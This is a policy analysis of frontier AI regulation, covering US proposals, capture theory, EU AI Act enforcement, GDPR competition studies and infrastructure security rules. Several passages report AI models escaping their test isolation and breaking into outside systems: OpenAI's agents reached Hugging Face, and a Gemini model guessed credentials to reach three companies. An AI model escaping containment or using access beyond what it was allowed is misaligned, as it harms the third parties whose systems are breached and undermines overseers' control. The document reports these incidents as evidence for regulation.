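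The third stage, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, followed on 21 October and dealt with legal duties as well as access. The blueprint starts from the idea of a "defender's window", a brief period in which the best tools for finding flaws are not yet widely available to attackers. Under the blueprint, governments and companies should use that time to repair insecure software, strengthen weak access controls and pay for neglected maintenance and recovery.

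The blueprint would require four groups to secure the systems they control:

- developers, who train the models
- inference providers, who host and run them
- deployers, who offer models or applications to the public
- users

For example, a hospital might use an application that a software firm built on a developer's model and runs on a cloud company's servers. The developer would have to protect the model and its own test systems, and the cloud company would have to protect its servers. The software firm would have to limit what the application can access, and the hospital would have to secure its staff accounts. If an attacker got in with a stolen hospital password, better security at the developer would not help much.

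OpenAI drew partly on its own failure in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Its models ran with reduced safeguards so that researchers could measure their full hacking abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The incident is a good argument for security duties that begin before release.

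Duties based on a company's role could reach many more firms than the state laws do. The medical-invoice start-up, for example, is exempt from the state laws but would count as a deployer. Basic security is a reasonable requirement for a company that handles medical records. The effect on competition would depend mostly on whether a small deployer also had to pay someone to certify its security.

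OpenAI's offer could also benefit it commercially, because defenders who train on its subsidised products may stay with them when the subsidy ends, and a small rival cannot give away $1 billion of access. Microsoft's plan would also expand access to AI tools for defence and speed up repairs to critical open-source software. The bills in Congress, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, focus on developers.

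### How a company can profit from regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit, because each company has more at stake than each consumer. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each. Few consumers will spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each company can profitably hire lobbyists. Stigler thought industries would especially want control over the entry of new competitors. Frontier AI fits the theory fairly well, because a few companies have a great deal at stake.

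Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a rule costs every firm $5 million a year. That is $5 per customer for a firm with a million customers and $100 per customer for a rival with 50,000. If the rival raises its prices or leaves the market, the larger firm may be able to charge more. It gains from the rule if it can raise its yearly price by more than $5 without losing customers.

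A size threshold can reverse this effect. If the smaller rival is exempt, only the larger firm pays the $5 million, so the rule slightly favours the rival. The original effect therefore applies mainly to firms just large enough to be covered, or to requirements that affect exempt firms indirectly.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described an alliance between people who support a rule for moral reasons and people who support it for commercial ones. When a US state banned Sunday sales of alcohol, Baptists approved for religious reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed a day without legal competition. The Baptists made a respectable public case for the ban, and this also helped the bootleggers.

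Critics of AI regulation compare safety groups to the Baptists who supported bans on alcohol sales on moral grounds, and frontier developers to the bootleggers who profited from those bans. The comparison fits calls for mandatory testing better than it fits the October draft. Safety groups and developers can both want a federal law and still disagree about almost everything in it. Many safety advocates attacked the draft, and Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry".

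Companies can also gain influence because regulators need their knowledge. A government that wants to test a frontier model needs access to the model, current testing methods and people who understand both, and developers have most of these. Microsoft wants governments to bring industry expertise "into implementation from the start", while keeping authority over the rules. Khan warned that an agency able to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. If the only people who can explain a test work for the companies being tested, officials may come to see the problem as those companies do, even without bribes or threats.

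### Rules that are too heavy and rules that are too light

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) distinguished capture that keeps competitors out from what Carpenter called corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it. The signs of the two are nearly opposite. Companies that want to keep competitors out would probably support demanding licences and expensive tests, while companies that want weaker rules would probably ask for vague duties, short deadlines for regulators and small fines. A company can want both, for example strict requirements for entering the market and few duties afterwards.

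Carpenter also argued that critics should meet a high standard of evidence before calling a rule captured. They need to explain what the public interest required, show that the policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused the change. Showing that a company benefits from a rule is not enough, since airlines benefit when safety rules make passengers less afraid to fly.

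*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of AI policy by Kevin Wei and colleagues, found that experts were more concerned about weak rules than about barriers to entry. The researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. They mainly feared that industry would prevent regulation, weaken it, or make it emphasise some goals at the expense of others.

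The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss (15 interviews). Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Seven experts mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media. These counts don't measure how much any channel changed a law, and the interviews took place before the federal proposals of 2026.

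Others put more weight on competition. Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that the risk of capture is serious and that supporters of safety regulation should weigh it against the benefits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long opposed licensing for AI developers, partly because it favours established firms. Their warnings apply most to the MONITOR Act, which would require permission before release, and less to a duty to publish a safety framework.

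Political spending suggests that much of the industry wants lighter rules. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It began in 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and said it had raised $125 million that year. It wants one national framework instead of differing state laws, and an early target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

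Some political money also supports regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. That is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had reported raising. The donation could reflect real concern about safety, a wish to burden competitors, or both. Neither group's budget is evidence that it changed a vote in Congress. However, it is hard to argue that frontier developers as a group are buying strict rules when some of the industry's richest people are paying to prevent them.

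### Which companies each proposal would help

The texts of the proposals are better evidence than the companies' motives. The table shows how each proposal could lead to either problem, even if nobody intended it.

| Proposal | How it could keep competitors out | How it could leave the rules weak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | New frontier firms must pay for audits and prepare for tests | CAISI cannot block a release, and a missed deadline lets a model through |
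| Anthropic, June | Firms that pass the financial cutoffs face full testing | Capable models from smaller firms are exempt |
| Anthropic, October draft | Little effect, because audits could be cheap | Evaluators certify themselves, and the government needs a court order |
| Microsoft, December | Tests may suit the methods of established developers | Government may depend on those developers for expertise |
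| FRONTIER Act, revised | Some cost for independent evaluation | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Every covered release needs approval | Testers may be reluctant to lose clients |
| SAFE AI Act draft | On-site testing and liability may be hard for a new firm to bear | Most duties start after 18 months |

OpenAI's plan has features of both kinds. Khan called its audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for start-ups about to enter the frontier tier, because OpenAI had not specified the threshold or who would pay. The plan would also stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products that rely on them for sensitive work. A small company that had built its product on an unevaluated open-weight model could then lose a government customer, even though the plan placed no duties on the company itself.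 Free evaluations for any developer who asks would remove most of that disadvantage.

But OpenAI's June plan gave CAISI no power to block competitors, a power that an incumbent would probably include if it mainly wanted to keep them out. The plan's most valuable feature for established developers is that they would make the final decision on every release. The plan therefore seems more likely to produce weak rules than high barriers to entry.

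Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Cheap audits are good for small firms, but a developer could choose the evaluator least likely to find a problem. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape their controls, and risks from automated AI research. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. That fear was reasonable after the June order, but it doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves.

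The MONITOR Act poses the greatest risk to new competitors. If approval takes two months, an established developer can keep selling its previous model, but a newcomer with only one model has nothing to sell and still has to pay its staff. The SAFE AI Act draft could have a similar effect, but developers could not choose a lenient evaluator because government employees would do the testing.

### Can better design prevent capture?

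The usual reply to the competition argument is that a high threshold would exempt almost every start-up. This reply is strong for companies that build on other developers' models, but weaker for the next company that might challenge the leaders, which matters more to competition than its size suggests. A public testing service could help by charging new entrants less or paying for their first evaluation.

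Publishing the standards would help against both kinds of capture, because outsiders can't object to a standard that only Google could meet, or to one that any model could pass, unless they can read it. Khan pointed out that OpenAI's plan omitted the usual public comment procedure for changing binding rules. The procedure takes time, but it lets small firms and security researchers respond to what large developers tell the agency. The agency could still keep individual test questions secret.

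Independent testers are useful only if they can report a bad result without fear of losing a client. Because there are so few clients, Congress could have the regulator assign auditors and set their fees. The government could also do the testing itself. Khan suggested that with about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. ARI also wanted the government to begin the testing and gradually transfer it to approved private firms as a market developed.

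That choice is becoming urgent because the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A company can hire an auditor by then, but it is much harder to build an auditing profession with agreed methods and a reputation to protect.

The strongest argument for binding rules is the companies' record. ARI wrote that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its safety commitments within two years. It did not list the episodes, but public examples include Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 from its unconditional promise and OpenAI's decision to let rivals' conduct affect its own requirements.

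At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assessed and managed severe risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking its promise, and the company denied doing so.

These episodes are not equally serious. Anthropic announced and explained its change, while the dispute over Gemini was partly about whether an experimental release counted. A company may also have a good reason to abandon a promise that proves impractical. But in each case the developer decided for itself what it still owed the public, and a competitor that had kept a stricter promise had no remedy. A binding standard would provide that remedy only if it was stricter than the promises it replaced, and neither OpenAI's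 June plan nor Anthropic's October draft guaranteed that it would be.

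## The European Union's AI Act and the competition record of its privacy law

The European Union's AI Act uses computation to decide which developers owe its strictest duties, with no revenue threshold. The Act became law in August 2024 and covers many uses of AI, from chatbots to software that screens job applicants. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

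The AI Act is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on competition. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, offers better evidence. It has applied one set of privacy rules to organisations of every size since 2018, and economists have studied what happened to the smaller ones.

### Duties for all models and for the most capable

Providers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the other two, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

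The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three US state laws. The text of the law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
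- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack

The provider should evaluate the model before first putting it on the market, and can use its own staff or outside testers (European Commission's *Recital 114*). The provider does not need government approval to release the model.

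The cybersecurity duty is mainly about theft and unauthorised access. It helps defenders indirectly, because a thief who copies a model's parameters can also strip out its safeguards. But it gives no one a right to use a model. European customers lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else, and the AI Act could not restore it. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that even the EU's own cybersecurity agency depended on an offer from Anthropic for access to Mythos.

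Because the Act has no revenue threshold, the hypothetical lab with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations owes the same four additional duties in Europe as a company with $20 billion in revenue. In the US, the lab publishes seven facts about the model and faces no fine. The start-up that adapts someone else's model to read medical invoices normally owes none of the model duties, although other parts of the Act may apply to its product. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation.

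The lower threshold also covers cheaper models. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. An illustrative compliance cost of $5 million a year is 36% of that, compared with about 4% for a run at the US threshold. A well-funded lab can still afford this, but the expense is no longer negligible.

DeepSeek-V3 falls below even the European threshold. However, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of business users. Unlike the state laws, the AI Act therefore provides a way to deal with an efficient but dangerous model, though it leaves developers below the threshold somewhat less certain of their obligations.

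The Act does not exempt open-weight models from the systemic-risk duties, so it treats open and closed models more equally than the White House framework does. However, a recall could not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

### Relief for small firms

Most of the Act's relief for small firms is in a different part, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Small firms can file simpler technical documents, run a simpler quality management system, and get priority access to sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff. According to its preamble, companies face a sudden change in obligations when they outgrow the definition of a small business. Lawmakers were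 trying to soften the same kind of threshold that Garicano and colleagues studied in France.

Little of this applies to a small company that trains frontier models. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small model providers to comply, but the maximum fine can be a larger share of their revenue than of a large provider's. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a model provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than the state laws' $1 million for a first violation. For a company with €300 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million, or 5% of its revenue. For high-risk systems, the Act instead caps smaller firms' fines at the lower of the two amounts. The Commission has to keep any fine proportionate,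 so a small lab is unlikely to face the maximum, but its investors can't rule it out.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not define an "adequate" level of cybersecurity or explain how to test a model. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with developers, researchers and civil society groups and published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

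Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign the Code at all (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the code of practice must still comply with the Act, and has to show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. It must therefore pay to design and defend its own method. Meta can easily afford that, but a new developer probably can't, so the new developer has a strong reason to sign a code that the established companies helped to shape.

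The Code is more useful to defenders than SB 53 in one respect, because it asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no catastrophe follows. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed, and models from all three still got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems after guessing credentials (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI's breach happened before the Commission could fine anyone, so it is evidence about how duties work without enforcement.

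### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

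Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the security questions went to only some providers because the Commission was already in close contact with others. That may be a sensible use of a small staff, but companies with the same duties received different treatment, and outsiders cannot check whether the difference was fair.

In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' breaches (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over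 documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). No fine appears to have followed by early December.

The procedure is slower and more predictable than the June order in the US, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission must send a second before it can fine the company for not answering. Rules in force since 10 August, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces, also let a company see the case file and reply in writing to preliminary findings before being fined for breaking the AI Act itself. The delay would be a drawback in an emergency, as it would be with the court order in Anthropic's October draft.

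Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the breaches. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's agents were evaluating an unreleased model, so on a literal reading the company may have owed no duties for it yet. But Article 55 mentions risks from "the development" of a model, and the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, applies incident reporting to a model's development as well as its use. These words would have little purpose if the duties began only at release. A court may have to decide. If the narrower reading prevails, the Act will miss breaches that happen during development, as a review just before launch would.

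Staffing may limit enforcement as much as the law does. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that campaigned for early enforcement, wanted the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

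### Which deadlines moved

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify EU digital law, including the AI Act. The AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The table compares the original timetable, most of which is in *Article 113* of the Act, with the amended one.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
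|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
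| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the frontier rules kept their dates. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules, some by 16 months and others by 12. They blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, and accepted that the resulting burden on companies was heavier than expected. The rules for AI models did not have to wait for formal standards because the Code of Practice was already available.

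The official text appeared only on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) called this "the very last minute". For eight months, companies had been preparing for a deadline that would probably be moved but was still legally in force.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause both the high-risk rules and the model rules for two years. Mistral still signed the Code of Practice within weeks. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 have said less publicly, and no published survey seems to compare them with those that wanted a delay. The closest evidence is advice from law firms. Garrigues expected many organisations to have to revisit their compliance plans, while Steptoe warned that the extra time was no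 reason to slow down.

A delay penalises the company that prepared on time. Suppose it spent €1 million to be ready for August 2026, while a rival waited. If capital costs 8% a year, spending the money 16 months early cost the company about €107,000. It may also have to redo some of the work when the standards are published. The rival loses nothing and learns that the next deadline may move too. A careful supplier may conclude that the deadlines for the model rules could also move, even though they have held so far.

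### Principles in law, details in a code

The Act's model rules resemble an approach that *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends for frontier AI. A principle states a goal, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule specifies the method, such as testing for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage companies to satisfy their wording rather than their purpose. Principles last longer but make it less clear what counts as compliance.

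Schuett and colleagues advised governments to begin mainly with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build regulators' expertise. They recommended making the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. In the EU, Article 55 sets out the principles and the Code provides most of the detail. The European Parliament and national governments must agree to any change to the Article, whereas the AI Office can organise a revision of the Code much faster.

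This solves the problem of SB 1047, whose computation threshold might have been outdated within weeks. But it can also bring back the uncertainty that durable rules are supposed to remove, because a company gains little certainty from a stable principle if the detail below it determines what the company has to do. The first version of the Code came out ten weeks after its legal deadline and 23 days before the duties began to apply. The Code also protects signatories less than they might expect. Under the July 2026 amendment, such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so a company could follow the Code and still be found in breach. Only a formal European standard, once there is one, creates that presumption.

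The argument for starting with principles rests partly on the assumption, which Schuett and colleagues state openly, that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. This is plausible for Google, which can assign a team of lawyers to each new draft, but less so for a lab about to train its first model above 10²⁵ operations. The EU's low threshold covers more such labs than the US state laws do. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions fail. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that unclear liability paralyses companies, but it does not measure these effects.

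A revisable code can still be durable if companies know when and how it will change. The Commission could, for example, give six months' notice of each revision and let models released under the old version stay under it for another year, unless a new danger is urgent. Developers would then know which tests apply before starting an expensive training run.

### What the privacy law did to competition

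The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after the EU adopted it. It requires organisations to have a legal reason for using personal data, such as consent, and to protect that data. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Firms with fewer than 250 staff get some relief from record-keeping, but the main duties apply to firms of every size.

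In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which companies supplied advertising, audience measurement and similar technology to more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the EU's privacy law took effect. A week after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

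Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the squares. If three suppliers have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the total is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If their shares become 60%, 25% and 15%, the total rises 17%, to 4,450. The increase in the study came mainly from suppliers that handled personal data and from the growing relative share of companies owned by Google and Facebook.

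A website could be liable if a supplier misused its visitors' data, and checking a small supplier takes about as much work as checking a large one. Keeping Google and dropping a few others therefore meant less work. It also meant that fewer companies collected personal data, which was one of the law's aims.

By the end of 2018, the overall number of suppliers and their concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, though the change persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have decided that enforcement was weaker than they had feared, which would mean the law had lost some of its force. Small suppliers may instead have adapted by learning to comply.

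*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google lost less business than other suppliers, so its market share rose. Even websites with little connection to the EU cut back on outside suppliers.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found the largest effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

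Losing apps that almost nobody used does little harm. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers and investors cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of attempts also removes some future successes. The study lacks a clean comparison group because the law affected apps throughout the store, so other changes at the same time, including Google's own policies, could account for part of the fall.

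In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in similar companies in the US, on the assumption that the two would otherwise have moved together. In a 2018 version, which covered only the first few months of the regulation, the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the US and the average amount per deal by 39.6%. The version published in 2021 again found fewer deals and less money. A short study can't show whether investors had left for good or were only waiting to see how regulators behaved.

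Evidence on company profits more directly supports the idea that equal duties burden firms unequally. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared firms in 61 countries by how much their industries sold to the EU. Profits fell by about 8% and sales by 2% at firms exposed to the EU's privacy law. The fall in profits was almost twice as large at small technology companies, while the largest ones showed no significant effect.

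Other studies found milder consequences. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) used records from online travel companies and found that the law let 12.5% of consumers disappear from the data. The remaining consumers were easier to follow over time and worth more to advertisers, which offset part of the loss. Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2022) compared news and media websites in the EU and the US and found no significant drop in the amount of new content that European sites produced.

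Together, the studies provide good evidence that the GDPR initially hurt small firms more than large ones. It is much less certain how much of the harm was permanent.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The GDPR applied to millions of organisations, most of which had never employed a privacy lawyer. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to a handful of developers that can pay at least $14 million for a training run, so a mass exit like the one in the app store is impossible. But each loss is more serious in such a small group. An app store with a million competitors can lose a thousand without much effect on prices, whereas if ten companies train frontier models and new duties discourage an eleventh, customers could lose that year's only new competitor. The venture investment study is therefore more relevant than the app study, despite its smaller numbers.

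The privacy law also restricted data that many companies needed. An advertising firm that lost access to personal data, for example, had a worse product to sell. Article 55 mostly requires tests, reports and security for a product that remains legal, so the cost should be closer to a fixed expense than to a loss of revenue. A developer that cannot make its model safe enough to sell would still lose revenue.

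The behaviour of websites is a better guide to how AI customers might behave. A hospital or software company that worries about its own liability may choose a model from a large developer that signed the Code, even if a smaller one offers an equally safe model. The Act weakens this incentive a little by requiring providers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, which makes less familiar models easier to check. Researchers could test for the effect by comparing smaller providers' share of business customers before and after August 2026. They would need to track that share for at least a year or two, because a study of the privacy law that stopped after three months would have missed the recovery.

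The GDPR's closest parallel in the Act is the set of basic duties for all general-purpose models. These duties cover far more companies than Article 55 does, and the copyright policy and training summary concern data, as the GDPR does. In August, the AI Office sent its copyright questions to more than 30 companies but its security questions only to developers of the most advanced models. If the Act repeats the privacy law's effects on small firms, those effects will probably appear first among the companies that received the copyright questions, where the duties do least for cybersecurity.

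## Cybersecurity rules for power grids, pipelines and water systems

Since the late 2000s, US power companies have had to meet cybersecurity standards that they help write. Pipeline operators had only voluntary guidelines until 2021, when the government began issuing emergency directives. Water systems still have few binding duties, because a legal challenge defeated the federal government's main attempt to add them.

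These sectors offer better evidence about security and durability than about competition. Most households can get electricity or water from only one local network, so a costly rule rarely drives customers to a rival.

### Standards for the power grid

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. The blackout, which was not caused by a cyberattack, led Congress to make reliability standards mandatory in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit organisation, develops the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether to make them binding. In 2008 FERC approved the first full set of Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which cover cybersecurity.

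Teams made up largely of industry specialists drafted the current standards and published the drafts for comment. Power companies, electricity users and public bodies then voted in separate blocs, and each draft needed two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write its own version.

The process for setting grid security standards is slow, but it gives companies plenty of notice. FERC approved a new standard for the physical security of grid sites on 10 September 2026, and companies have until 1 October 2028 to comply, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026).

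The cybersecurity standards sort a company's computer systems by how much harm their failure or misuse could do to the grid:

- High-impact systems run the largest control centres.
- Medium-impact systems include those that could shut down 1,500 megawatts or more at a single power plant.
- Low-impact systems are the rest of those that run the high-voltage network.

For high- and medium-impact systems, companies must check the backgrounds of staff with access, control remote connections, and look for new security patches at least every 35 days. For low-impact systems, they have fewer duties, such as basic access controls and an incident response plan. The standards don't cover the local lines that carry power to homes.

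This is close to an equal rule, because a company's duties depend on what its equipment could do to the grid, not on its revenue. But the categories can miss the combined risk of several smaller plants. Four 400-megawatt plants together produce more than one 1,500-megawatt plant, yet each could count as low-impact. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2019 that FERC had approved the threshold without assessing a coordinated attack on several sites.

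Regional organisations audit companies for NERC, and they audit those that operate large parts of the grid about every three years. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day, so a ten-day violation could in theory cost more than $10 million, far above the limits in the state AI laws. Actual grid fines are usually far below the maximum, and many minor violations bring none. One of the largest fines, a $10 million settlement in 2019, covered 127 violations by a company that NERC did not name.

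### Emergency directives for pipelines

In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline for about a week. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security. Its guidelines were voluntary and it did not track who followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for Congress.

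TSA used emergency powers that spring and summer to issue two directives requiring operators of critical pipelines to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, look for weaknesses and adopt specific protective measures. Operators complained that the measures suited office computers better than the equipment that controls valves and pumps. To install a patch on that equipment, an operator may have to interrupt the flow of fuel. Operators also objected to short deadlines and said TSA had consulted them too little.

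TSA changed its approach after a year, with a July 2022 directive that set out the results operators had to achieve and let them choose the methods. For example, TSA (2022) told operators to reduce the risk from unpatched systems "in a timely manner using a risk-based methodology". An operator that could not safely patch an old controller might instead cut it off from other networks. Each operator had to get TSA's approval for a plan of its security measures, prepare a separate plan for incidents, and regularly test its defences. TSA argued that this approach let companies pick "the most appropriate security measures" for their own systems (quoted in CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners*).

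The requirements have lasted much longer than most emergency measures. TSA (2023) renewed the directive with updates, and a Department of Homeland Security notice (DHS, 2025) records another extension in July 2024. A further version took effect in May 2025, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by the security company Dragos. The requirements could have changed at each renewal, but operators' core duties have stayed much the same since 2022.

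In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule for 115 pipeline systems and 178 rail and bus operators. Public comments closed in February 2025, but TSA had still not finished the rule in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service noted that President Trump's orders to reduce regulation could delay the rule or narrow its scope.

The pipeline directives began almost as abruptly as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, but they applied to every operator TSA had designated as critical. In response to complaints, TSA changed how operators could comply but still required them to protect their systems.

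### The failed memorandum on water systems

In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent states a memorandum about sanitary surveys, the regular inspections of public water systems. The agency interpreted its existing rules as requiring state inspectors to check cybersecurity wherever a water system used computers to control its equipment. If an inspector found a significant weakness, the state had to make the utility fix it.

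Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa, joined by two associations of water utilities, challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court. They argued that EPA had created a new duty without the public comment procedure and had exceeded its powers. They also objected to the cost for small utilities and doubted that inspectors trained in water safety could judge computer security. The court suspended the memorandum in July 2023. EPA withdrew it in October, about seven months after issuing it and before the court had decided whether it was lawful.

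A 2018 law still requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare an emergency plan, but it does not set a minimum level of cybersecurity. About four-fifths of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are small enough to be exempt.

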